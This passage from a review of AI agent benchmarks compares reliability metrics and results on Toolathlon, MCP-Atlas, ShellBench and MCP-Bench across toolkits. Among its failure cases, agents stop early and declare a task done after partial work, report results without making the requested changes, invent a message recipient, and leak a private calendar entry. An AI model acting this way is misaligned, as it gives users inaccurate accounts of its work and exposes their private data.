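Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording. Gupta also compared two ways of running the model. ReAct alternates between reasoning and actions, while Reflexion adds a written review of what went wrong. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so the review did not help in this test.

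These results are too limited to rank current agents. Gupta tested only two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 short tasks with two runs per condition. The drop from 96.9% to 88.1% is 14 more failures in 160 runs of the same few tasks. The design is more useful than the numbers because it tests wording and tool faults together, and separate tests could miss an agent that handles either problem but not both at once.

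### Twelve metrics from Princeton

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed a broader set of measures in February 2026 and revised it in June. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be dangerous, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out alike? | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
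| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often and how seriously does it break rules? | Compliance, severity of harm |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task five times, calculate the success rate *p*, and average this quantity over the tasks:

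(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. The February version gave 0 to any task with mixed results because of a formula error that readers pointed out.

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when they are reworded scores 0.75.

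The predictability metrics use the agent's own estimate, made after each task, of how likely it is to have succeeded. Calibration compares the average estimate with the actual success rate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher estimate, and random estimates would score about 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities:

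1 − average of (c − y)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

For safety, a language model looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer, and rates the harm as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average harm of those violations)

If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and the average harm of those violations is 0.5, its safety score is 0.95. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

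### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known errors. They repeated each task, reworded the requests, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

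Researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton's live results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

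The separate scores are more informative for work across toolkits. Changes to tool names and data formats did little harm, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00 and nine of the 15 agents scoring at least 0.95. This agrees with Kraishan's finding that agents usually cope with a renamed parameter. But the changes kept the meaning of the data, so they did not test what happens when a unit or half of a list is missing. Rewording the user's request did more harm, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96.

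Discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the agents' confidence poorly predicted which tasks had failed. A harness that sends a person only the results the agent is unsure about would therefore miss many failures.

### Objections to the Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that is always right is also consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect. The ThinkingBox results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support their argument. In *New Paper*, a newsletter article about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would remain a separate concern for unsupervised high-stakes work until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%.

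Consistency is not always desirable either. A user who wants ideas for a story does not want the same ones every time, and an agent that varies its route may find a way around a broken tool. The researchers reply that users can leave out any metric that does not suit their purpose. For the homework task, users could reasonably leave out the order of actions, since it doesn't matter which student the agent grades first.

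The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they took the dimensions from established engineering fields and settled the list of metrics before running the experiments. This guards against choosing metrics to fit the results, but it does not show that the metrics can be compared fairly with accuracy.

There is reason to doubt that comparison, because the narrow range of reliability scores is partly a product of the formulas. On the live page, the least accurate agent (16.7%) scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and the most accurate (80.0%) scores 0.85. The weaker agent scores nearly as high because failing a task every time counts as consistent. Many older models already had robustness scores close to 1, so those scores could not rise much.

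By contrast, the Brier score can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that always states its own average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though its estimates are no better at identifying failures. For these reasons, the overall score is weaker evidence of a lag than individual results, such as low discrimination or tasks that an agent solves only sometimes. Reporting pass^k also helps, because consistent failure cannot raise it.

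Reliability may still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that if the trend in the February results continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt the trend will hold, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for agents in general, which tasks they will face or what the conditions will be, so they offer their metrics as a working substitute. A university that uses an agent only for grading could come closer to the engineers' definition because it knows the tasks and the toolkits. It could count any wrong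 grade as a failure and measure how many classes the agent grades without one.

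## What agents achieve on tasks that span several toolkits

Benchmarks test agents on tasks, toolkits and success rules that their developers fix in advance. They can therefore estimate an agent's reliability before a university lets it into its courses, but less accurately than counting its wrong grades afterwards. On Toolathlon, the benchmark that includes the homework task, Anthropic's best model completed 38.6% of its runs in October 2025. By July 2026, a newer Anthropic model completed 80.6% on a corrected version. The newer model completed only 26% of the tasks on another benchmark with more applications, so a single score is weak evidence of how well an agent works across toolkits in general.

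### Toolathlon in 2025

Toolathlon has 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. Li and colleagues looked for tasks that need several applications and kept the requests as short and vague as real ones. In one task, a user asks the agent to enter job applicants' details from their résumés into Notion, a notes and database application. The request does not give the format, so the agent has to infer it from the existing entries. In 72 of the tasks, the agent starts with realistic files or records already in place, because a full mailbox is harder to work with than an empty one.

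Each task has its own script that checks the result. In one task, the agent had to go through the work of more than ten developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add their new tasks to a Notion page. Claude Sonnet 4 did not look through all the files, and the script found 91 rows in Notion instead of the required 116. The benchmark gives no partial credit, so the run failed.

Li and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a pass@1 of 38.6%, a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. GPT-5 came second with a pass@1 of 30.6%, and a higher reasoning setting did not improve its score. The best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 20.1%. These models are now old, but the study's analysis of failures covers several problems from earlier sections.

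### Where the 2025 runs went wrong

Some agents called tools that did not exist. The leading models rarely did this, and Li and colleagues think such mistakes probably lowered the scores of the others. Every model also made calls that produced an error when the tool ran, for example because a parameter was wrong or a file was missing. Models with more of these errors did not have clearly lower overall scores. One possible reason is that agents can learn how a tool works from its error messages.

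For most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. This does not show that the errors caused the failures, because difficult tasks give an agent more chances to make a bad call and are also harder to finish.

Long tool results were another problem. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of runs included a result that was too long for the harness to return whole, such as the code of a web page or the full contents of a database. Most models succeeded less often in these runs, even though many of the tasks needed only simple logic, such as comparing prices. The agents got stuck trying to process the text.

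Task length affected success less than the compounding argument implies. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns that agents took. Success was generally lower in groups with more turns, but the medium and long groups did not differ clearly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the long tasks than on the medium ones. The number of turns is an imperfect measure of length, though, because a task looks shorter if agents give up on it early.

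Li and colleagues suspect that many of the failures happen because agents give up early. In one task, a user wanted a spreadsheet of the most popular songs of the 1940s, with a separate sheet for each year. Grok Code Fast 1 completed the sheet for 1940, told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and called the "done" tool.

Other agents failed to find an indirect route. One user asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to add licence information to pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face's MCP server had no tool for changing the pages, but the agent could have written a short program using an access token from a file the user had pointed out. Instead it kept trying the server and searching the web, then reported the correct licence without updating any page. Agents showed the same weakness on PlanBench-XL.

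### The corrected version in 2026

In June 2026 Toolathlon's developers released Toolathlon-Verified, for which people had reviewed the requests, correct results and checking scripts. Anthropic reports results for four of its models in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The table also includes the best result from 2025.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
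|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verified | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |

Opus 5 passed all three runs on 73.1% of tasks (its pass^3). If it had the same 80.6% chance of success on every task, that figure would be about 52% (0.806³), so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. Each model attempted each of the 108 tasks three times, so the published percentages are enough to work out how many tasks it passed in none, one, two or three runs.

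| Successful runs out of three | Tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (original) | Tasks, Claude Opus 5 (Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 14 |
| One | 9 | 6 |
| Two | 25 | 9 |
| Three | 22 | 79 |

Opus 5 failed 63 runs, 42 of them on the 14 tasks it never passed. If every task had been equally difficult, it would be expected to fail fewer than one task three times in a row. As with GPT-6 Astra on ThinkingBox, most failures came from tasks that a few trial runs could identify.

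Some of the 14 may be impossible to pass. Anthropic left a few known defects in the checking scripts, such as an expected answer that uses a GitHub project's old name. These defects affect every model equally, but they lower the highest score an agent can reach.

The benchmark's new version also complicates the comparison with 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was tested on the uncorrected tasks in a different harness, so some of its 52 complete failures may have been due to errors in the benchmark. But such errors cannot easily explain the 34 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 passed once or twice, because the script had accepted at least one correct result for each. Opus 5 had only 15 such tasks, so consistency has probably improved along with the success rate.

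Anthropic ran these tests itself. Its scores for two models are higher than those on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which gives 71.6% for Sonnet 5 and 76.2% for Opus 4.8. The leaderboard's harness produced no record in 8 of Sonnet 5's 324 runs and 11 of Opus 4.8's, and the leaderboard counts these as failures. Leaving them out would raise the scores to about 73.4% and 78.9%, within about a point of Anthropic's. Anthropic's method makes sense for comparing models, but the leaderboard's method also counts the runs where a user would get no result because the agent never started.

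### A harder test with 47 applications

The same system card reports a much lower score on AutomationBench, a benchmark from the automation company Zapier that puts an agent in a simulated business with 47 applications, such as customer databases and chat. Given a single request, the agent must search for the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on one another, and look up and follow company policies. A task counts as complete only if every check of the final state succeeds. Opus 5 scored 26.0%, compared with 17.0% for Opus 4.8.

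Toolathlon makes it easier to find the right tools, because its harness connects only the toolkits that each task needs, always fewer than ten. An AutomationBench agent has to discover the functions for itself. The score of 26.0% does not show how much this difference matters, because AutomationBench also includes policies and deliberately misleading information. Its leaderboard uses private tasks as well, so developers cannot have trained their models on them.

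### MCP-Atlas: 1,000 questions across 36 servers

MCP-Atlas is larger than Toolathlon, but its tasks are shorter and end with an answer to a question. Scale AI, a company that provides data and tests for AI developers, built it with a researcher from the National University of Singapore. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 36 real MCP servers and 220 tools. Almost all the tasks (98.6%) need at least two servers. *MCP-Atlas* reports that 51.7% need two, 38.2% need three and 8.7% need four or more. For each task the agent sees 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average, and needs about four.

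The expected answer to each task is a list of separate claims. A language model compares the agent's answer with each claim and gives 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The task's coverage is the average of these scores, and the agent passes if the coverage is at least 0.75.

In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on advertising, and for the start date and target locality of the company's own most engaging advertising campaign. The abstract is in an online collection of papers, and the campaign records are in Notion. The expected answer has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie for the most engaging campaign, the campaigns' start dates, and their localities. The table includes two real answers from Scale AI's leaderboard page and two invented ones.

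| Answer | Claim scores | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5: finds the paper but no campaign | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | Fail |
| GPT-5: gives all the information | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Invented: gets one of the three localities wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Invented: leaves out all the localities | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | Pass |

GLM-4.5 failed because it looked in the wrong toolkit. It searched a store of notes, which held information about construction companies, and told the user it could not find the campaigns. The benchmark deliberately includes a tool that reads those notes as one of the distractors for this task.

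As the invented answers illustrate, an agent can pass a task on MCP-Atlas without doing everything the user asked. It can miss one claim out of five and still pass, though missing one out of three lowers its coverage to 0.67 and it fails. The judge is also instructed to accept most numbers within 5% of the correct value, which is reasonable for an estimate but not for an invoice. A pass on MCP-Atlas is therefore a weaker result than a pass on Toolathlon, where the whole final state has to satisfy the script.

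The advertising task also shows why 98.6% overstates how many tasks cross between toolkits in the sense used here. The agent needs two servers, but it could look up the campaigns before finding the paper, or without finding it at all, because neither toolkit's calls need a result from the other. Most of the benchmark's tasks do include calls that depend on earlier results, but both calls may use the same server, as when the agent finds the advertising database in Notion and then queries it.

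### How scores on MCP-Atlas rose

Claude Opus 4.5 led the early leaderboard with a pass rate of 62.3%. By October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 88.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 87.2%. Part of the rise of almost 26 percentage points came from changes Scale AI made to its method in April 2026. It introduced a better judge, retried calls after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls.

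Scale AI then scored all the models again, and Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.8% without any change to the model. Under the new method, Muse Spark 1.1 scores about 18 points higher than Opus 4.5. Using Opus 4.5's old score would make the gap 7.5 points larger, which shows how much the limits and the scoring can affect an agent's apparent ability.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little, because the margins of error for the two leading models are about two points each. Scores also depend on the judge. In an earlier comparison of 20 models, three language models judged the same answers, and the pass rate of each model being tested varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

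Half of the 1,000 tasks are public, and nearly all of the 20 models scored higher on these than on the private half, by up to 9.6 points. This may be because developers trained their models on the public tasks, or because the public tasks are easier. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gap as a reason for further checks, not as evidence of memorization.

### Why agents fail on MCP-Atlas

A language model also sorted about 6,900 failures by these 20 models into 11 categories. Failures of understanding, stopping or synthesis made up 63.3% of the total. The largest group was stopping too early (18.7%), followed by misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining the results wrongly (12.0%). Problems with tool calls made up the other 36.7%:

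- The agent called no tool at all (10.5%).
- It failed to recover from an error (10.3%).
- It chose the wrong tool (9.0%).
- It called a tool with bad parameters (6.9%).

Choosing the wrong tool is thus a fairly small part of the problem here. It might be a larger part in a harness that offers hundreds of tools instead of 15.

The mix of failure reasons changes in newer models, but percentages of failures can mislead when the total number of failures is falling. The next table shows the share of all 1,000 tasks that each model failed for each reason, calculated by multiplying each percentage by the model's overall failure rate.

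| Reason for failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 12.2% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 3.3% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Other mistakes of understanding or reasoning | 6.9% | 10.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 2.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Other problems with tool calls | 4.1% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
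| All failures | 29.4% | 24.7% | 23.2% | 20.9% |

Both newer models almost never gave up early, and they rarely chose the wrong tool. They more often collected the information and then combined it wrongly. This may be partly because they kept going, since an agent that stops halfway never gets to combine its results.

*MCP-Atlas* concludes that handling tools no longer holds back the leading agents. The table only partly supports this. Tool-call problems other than choosing the wrong tool rose to about 7% of all tasks in both newer models. One reason for GPT-5.5's rise was that it more often answered without calling any tool, which accounted for about 3% of all tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4. The categories are also uncertain, because the judge assigned only one main cause to each failure and used one known solution as a guide.

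The benchmark does not report repeated runs, so its results include no pass^k and do not show which tasks an agent always fails and which it fails only sometimes. It grades only the final answer, so it cannot detect wrong changes to records.

### ShellBench and the newest models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the second half of 2026. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. A typical task gives the agent a request of about 40 words and a workspace of 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and saved web pages. Some of the information is out of date or contradictory.

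In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that suits everyone at a dinner. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that another group has booked the whole place for the evening. A second restaurant has a table, but at the farther of its two branches. The agent has to combine these facts with the guests' budgets, diets and travel times, and say which files it relied on.

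Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. A language model graded 90 of the tasks against a list of criteria, and code tested the other ten. The agent had to satisfy every criterion to pass.

The three best models were close on pass@1: GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4%. Astra solved 75.1% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% in all three (pass^3). If every task had been equally difficult, its pass^3 would have been only about 24%, so its failures also clustered in particular tasks.

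These scores understate how often the agents reached the right conclusion. In the dinner task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Of the runs that failed, 331 did so only because the answer did not name all the files that supported it. Those runs still gave the user the right restaurant, but left out sources the user would need to check the answer. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks.

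Other failures were more serious. In a task about freight bills, 40% of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Across all tasks, 9.9% of the runs that met every criterion for correct work broke a safety criterion. In one task, the agent could use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment, but failed if it revealed the entry in its reply. An agent can therefore copy every value accurately between toolkits and still fail, because some information should not leave the application it came from.

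### How much the harness matters

The choice of harness made little difference on average across the 11 models that ran in every harness, but it could affect an individual model much more.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
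| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in Pi and trailed it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, so a test in only one harness could have put either model ahead. The three OpenAI models made more than twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as they did on average. The experiment by Koc and colleagues cannot show why these models did worse there, because switching harnesses changed the instructions, tools and software all at once.

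The ranking of the harnesses also depended on the grading criteria. Codex rose from fourth place to first without the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information. OpenClaw, which comes from the same foundation as the paper's lead author, had the highest average under the full criteria, but its lead over Pi was only 0.01 points, too small to be a reason for choosing it.

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leading models in these tests, also judged the runs. In a sample of individual criteria, its verdicts matched those of human graders 89.9% of the time. The graders overturned 16 of its 80 failing verdicts and 12 of its 198 passing ones. Because a run fails if it misses a single criterion, these mistakes may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

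An inconsistent judge also lowers pass^3. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged pieces of work several times, six received both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026) warns in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. Astra's 48.8% is therefore hard to compare with Opus 5's 73.1% on Toolathlon-Verified, where scripts grade the work.

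ShellBench also tests movement between toolkits less directly than Toolathlon does. Much of its information comes from email, calendars and chat, but the agent often finds it in exported files, which can all be read with the same file tools. The agent then has to reconcile the facts, but it may never have to convert an identifier from one application for use in another.

### Comparing the benchmarks

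The three main benchmarks measure different things, so their scores do not form a single scale.

| Benchmark | Toolkits | Tasks | When a run succeeds | Repeated runs | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 32 applications | 108 | A script accepts the final state | Three | Whether the agent could find the right toolkits among many others |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 MCP servers | 1,000 | The answer covers at least 75% of the claims | None reported | Whether the agent would succeed again, or left the records correct |
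| ShellBench | Workspaces of files, some with simulated applications | 100 | The work meets every criterion or passes the code tests | Three in each setting | Whether the agent can pass values between separate toolkits |

Scores from a model's developer need care even when accurate, because the test settings can differ from ordinary use. For Toolathlon-Verified, Anthropic ran its models at maximum effort and without the safety classifiers that can pass a request to an older model in ordinary use. On ShellBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% at its lowest effort level and 48.9% at its highest, although the three leading models gained only about three to four points. A user with the default settings may therefore see less reliable results than those in the system card. Independent results offer some reassurance, since Anthropic's figure of 85.8% for Opus 5 on MCP-Atlas matches the one on Scale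 AI's leaderboard.

None of these benchmarks tests agents on the same task with both one toolkit and several, so when an agent fails, the score alone cannot show whether it would have managed the same work inside one application.

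## Whether crossing between toolkits is itself a cause of failure

Crossing between toolkits is itself a cause of failure if plans that use several toolkits fail more often than plans that use one, when the number of steps the task needs, the number of tools the agent can see, and the difficulty of the content are all held fixed. If so, the agent in the homework task should give more wrong grades when the test results and the gradebook belong to separate toolkits than when they belong to the same one.

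A low score on a cross-toolkit benchmark does not show that crossing between toolkits caused the failures, because tasks that need several toolkits usually also take more steps and show the agent more tools. The requests can also be less clear, as in Toolathlon, whose developers deliberately kept them short and vague. A task's content also affects its difficulty. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks and found that some categories were hard for every model. For 31% of the tasks, no model succeeded in all three runs.

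Comparing a web agent's raw success rates on single-site and cross-site tasks can be misleading, because the cross-site tasks may also be longer. One agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 70.7% of single-site tasks and 25.0% of cross-site tasks. Among the tasks it completed, the cross-site ones took a median of 17 decisions, compared with nine for the single-site ones. The evaluation also included only 48 cross-site tasks, compared with 764 single-site tasks.

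### One server or several on MCP-Bench

MCP-Bench has 56 tasks that need one server, 30 that need two and 18 that need three. A language model wrote all the tasks by the same method and made the requests vague as part of it. Every task also has ten irrelevant servers attached. The groups therefore differ less in wording and in the number of visible tools than they would in ordinary work.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines automatic checks of the tool calls with a language model's ratings of the agent's result, tool use and planning. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean the agent completed 75% of tasks. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, along with the number of rounds. A round is a turn in which the agent plans and calls one or more tools.

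| Model | Score, one server | Score, several servers | Rounds, one server | Rounds, several servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.749 | 0.750 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| o3 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.704 | 0.673 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.702 | 0.649 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.684 | 0.678 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.581 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.590 | 0.520 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
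| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.415 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.621 | 0.590 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

Eighteen of the 20 models scored lower on tasks with several servers, but the average drop was only 0.03. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all attempted the same tasks. If the 48 tasks with several servers happened to be harder, nearly every model would do worse on them. Those tasks were longer, and the researchers describe the number of servers as a "task difficulty axis".

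According to the paper, the total fell mainly because agents handled dependencies and parallel calls less well, but its tables show average drops of only about 0.02 and 0.01 on the separate ratings for these skills. The ratings for choosing suitable tools and supplying accurate arguments each fell by 0.09, and both fell for all 20 models. Poor tool choices and inaccurate arguments are the mistakes that mismatched toolkits should cause. Yet the rating for fulfilling the user's request did not fall on average, and it rose for 13 models. Agents seem to have made more mistakes along the way without delivering a worse result.

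### Six kinds of query on MCP-AgentBench

MCP-AgentBench has six groups of 100 queries. The groups differ in the number of servers and in how calls depend on one another. A language model decides whether the agent's answer meets the user's need. Guo and colleagues ran ten models with ReAct, and seven of them also with native tool calling, where the model writes calls in the format its developer trained it to use. The table shows pass rates averaged over these 17 combinations of model and method.

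| Calls the query needs | One server | Several servers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Several independent calls | 53% | 36% | 17 points |
| A sequence of dependent calls | 49% | 38% | 11 points |

The gap was wider for independent calls, where nothing has to pass between tools, than for dependent calls, where one tool's output feeds the next. If carrying values between toolkits were the main problem, the gap should be widest for dependent calls. Independent calls may have the wider gap because agents leave out part of a multi-part request, since Guo and colleagues list omissions among the common errors. With 100 queries per group, however, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

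The first row shows a gap even though a single call can reach only one server. The groups with several servers offer the agent close to 128 tools, while the average server has fewer than six. The longer list of tools could therefore explain some of the gap in every row.

The method of calling tools could reverse the result. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 56% of one-server queries and 42% of multi-server queries. With native tool calling, it passed 56% and 60%. Guo and colleagues explain that it tended to answer simple queries from memory and use the tools for more complex ones. Qwen3-235B went the other way, dropping from 63% to 17% with native tool calling, often because it made no call. Since the gap depends so much on the calling method, it cannot be due to the toolkits alone.

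### Benchmarks that do not separate the two

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 101 tasks by difficulty, not by the number of servers each task needs. GPT-5 completed 87% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones. In a separate test, the researchers kept the tasks the same and raised the number of visible servers from six to 15. The strongest models' performance stayed largely stable, while that of weaker models often declined. This test isolates the effect of a longer server list, but it can't show whether crossing between servers causes failures because the number of crossings stayed the same.

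*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups its 231 tasks by field, such as navigation or financial analysis. Most fields centre on one main server, with others added for support, and GPT-5 still completed only 43.7% of the tasks. The researchers had replaced any task that a model could solve consistently within five tries. This selection makes one-server tasks hard too, so it could hide any effect of crossing between toolkits.

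*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on simulated personal applications, offers a more direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20% on content-management tasks and 47% on social-media tasks, each built around one personal application. It scored 41% on tasks that combined the workplace application Lark with others, so the kind of application mattered more than the number. Among the three groups of tasks that combined several applications, most models did worst on the one with the most varied mix. However, every score in that group is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests that it contains few tasks.

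### Whether the gap shrinks in stronger models

On MCP-Bench, the five highest-scoring models scored an average of 0.015 lower with several servers than with one, and the other fifteen scored 0.036 lower, though the drops did not consistently follow the ranking. Wang and colleagues count Qwen3-235B among the stable models, but its drop of 0.053 was the second largest. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, dropped only 0.023, perhaps because its score had less room to fall.

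MCP-AgentBench gives less support, because the best combination overall, Qwen3-235B with ReAct, still lost 15 points with several servers. These comparisons all use models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether late-2026 models still have a gap.

### Arguments for and against a boundary effect

Mismatched identifiers are the most concrete reason to expect that crossing between toolkits causes failures. In an MCP-Persona task, a user asked the agent to message a supervisor, whose Lark ID was available. The agent used WeCom, another messaging application, and invented a recipient. It could not have made that mistake with only one messaging toolkit.

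But identifiers can also differ within a toolkit. Another MCP-Persona task gave a colleague's phone number, but the calendar tool required an internal user ID. Weaker models often skipped the lookup and entered the phone number or a made-up ID. The lookup and calendar tools appear to belong to the same application. Reactome similarly has two numbering systems for species. These cases suggest that inconsistent conventions may matter more than crossing between toolkits.

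An experiment in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) supports that view. It used small calendar, task and mail services, each built in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. An agent completed one task, then attempted a similar one on either the same version or the other. The services accepted outdated calls without returning an error. Real toolkits also differ in this way. For example, two MCP servers for the task manager Todoist number priorities in opposite directions.

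When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents succeeded at the later task in 100% of runs if the version stayed the same and in 23% if it changed. Agents with no earlier task succeeded in 63%. With full documentation, agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, while those used to the other version succeeded in 26% to 49%. An unfamiliar convention therefore caused few failures when the documentation explained it. Agents failed more often after using a different convention because they copied their earlier call without checking.

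This is good evidence that a change of convention can cause failures, since the two groups with experience differed only in the version they had used first. It is indirect evidence about toolkits, because Xu and colleagues changed a service behind the same tool names, whereas the names usually differ between two toolkits, which might prompt the agent to check. They also tested only six models. Telling agents to read back what they had written raised success from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but they made more than three times as many model calls as agents whose experience was still valid.

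Separate permissions are another plausible cause, because an agent may be allowed to read a record in one application and not in the next. The comparisons above provide little evidence on this. MCP-Persona, for instance, used test accounts and access tokens that were set up in advance. Permissions can also vary within a single application, which can give an account different rights over different records.

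A trip can be left half booked when the toolkits involved don't share a transaction, and the model cannot create one by reasoning. MCP-AgentBench cannot detect this problem because it excludes servers that keep state. However, a single toolkit avoids the problem only if its developer provides a way to undo all the steps together. Many of the faults that cause duplicate actions, such as a lost reply, can also occur with one service.

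A common protocol, however, should make crossings easier. It does prevent many malformed calls. On MCP-Bench, 99.5% of GPT-5's calls matched the tool's schema with several servers, compared with 99.1% with one. But Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that MCP does not determine whether a call is safe to repeat or what proves that it worked. Wang changed only the interface, keeping the task, records, fault and model the same, and found that interfaces that handled these two issues explicitly reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Crossing between toolkits could therefore still cause failures under a common protocol, although this experiment did not vary the number of toolkits.

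Training on many tools might also teach models to handle differences between them. GPT-5's almost unchanged score and o3's small drop on MCP-Bench are consistent with this, but the results of Xu and colleagues show that experience with one convention can make an agent worse at the next.

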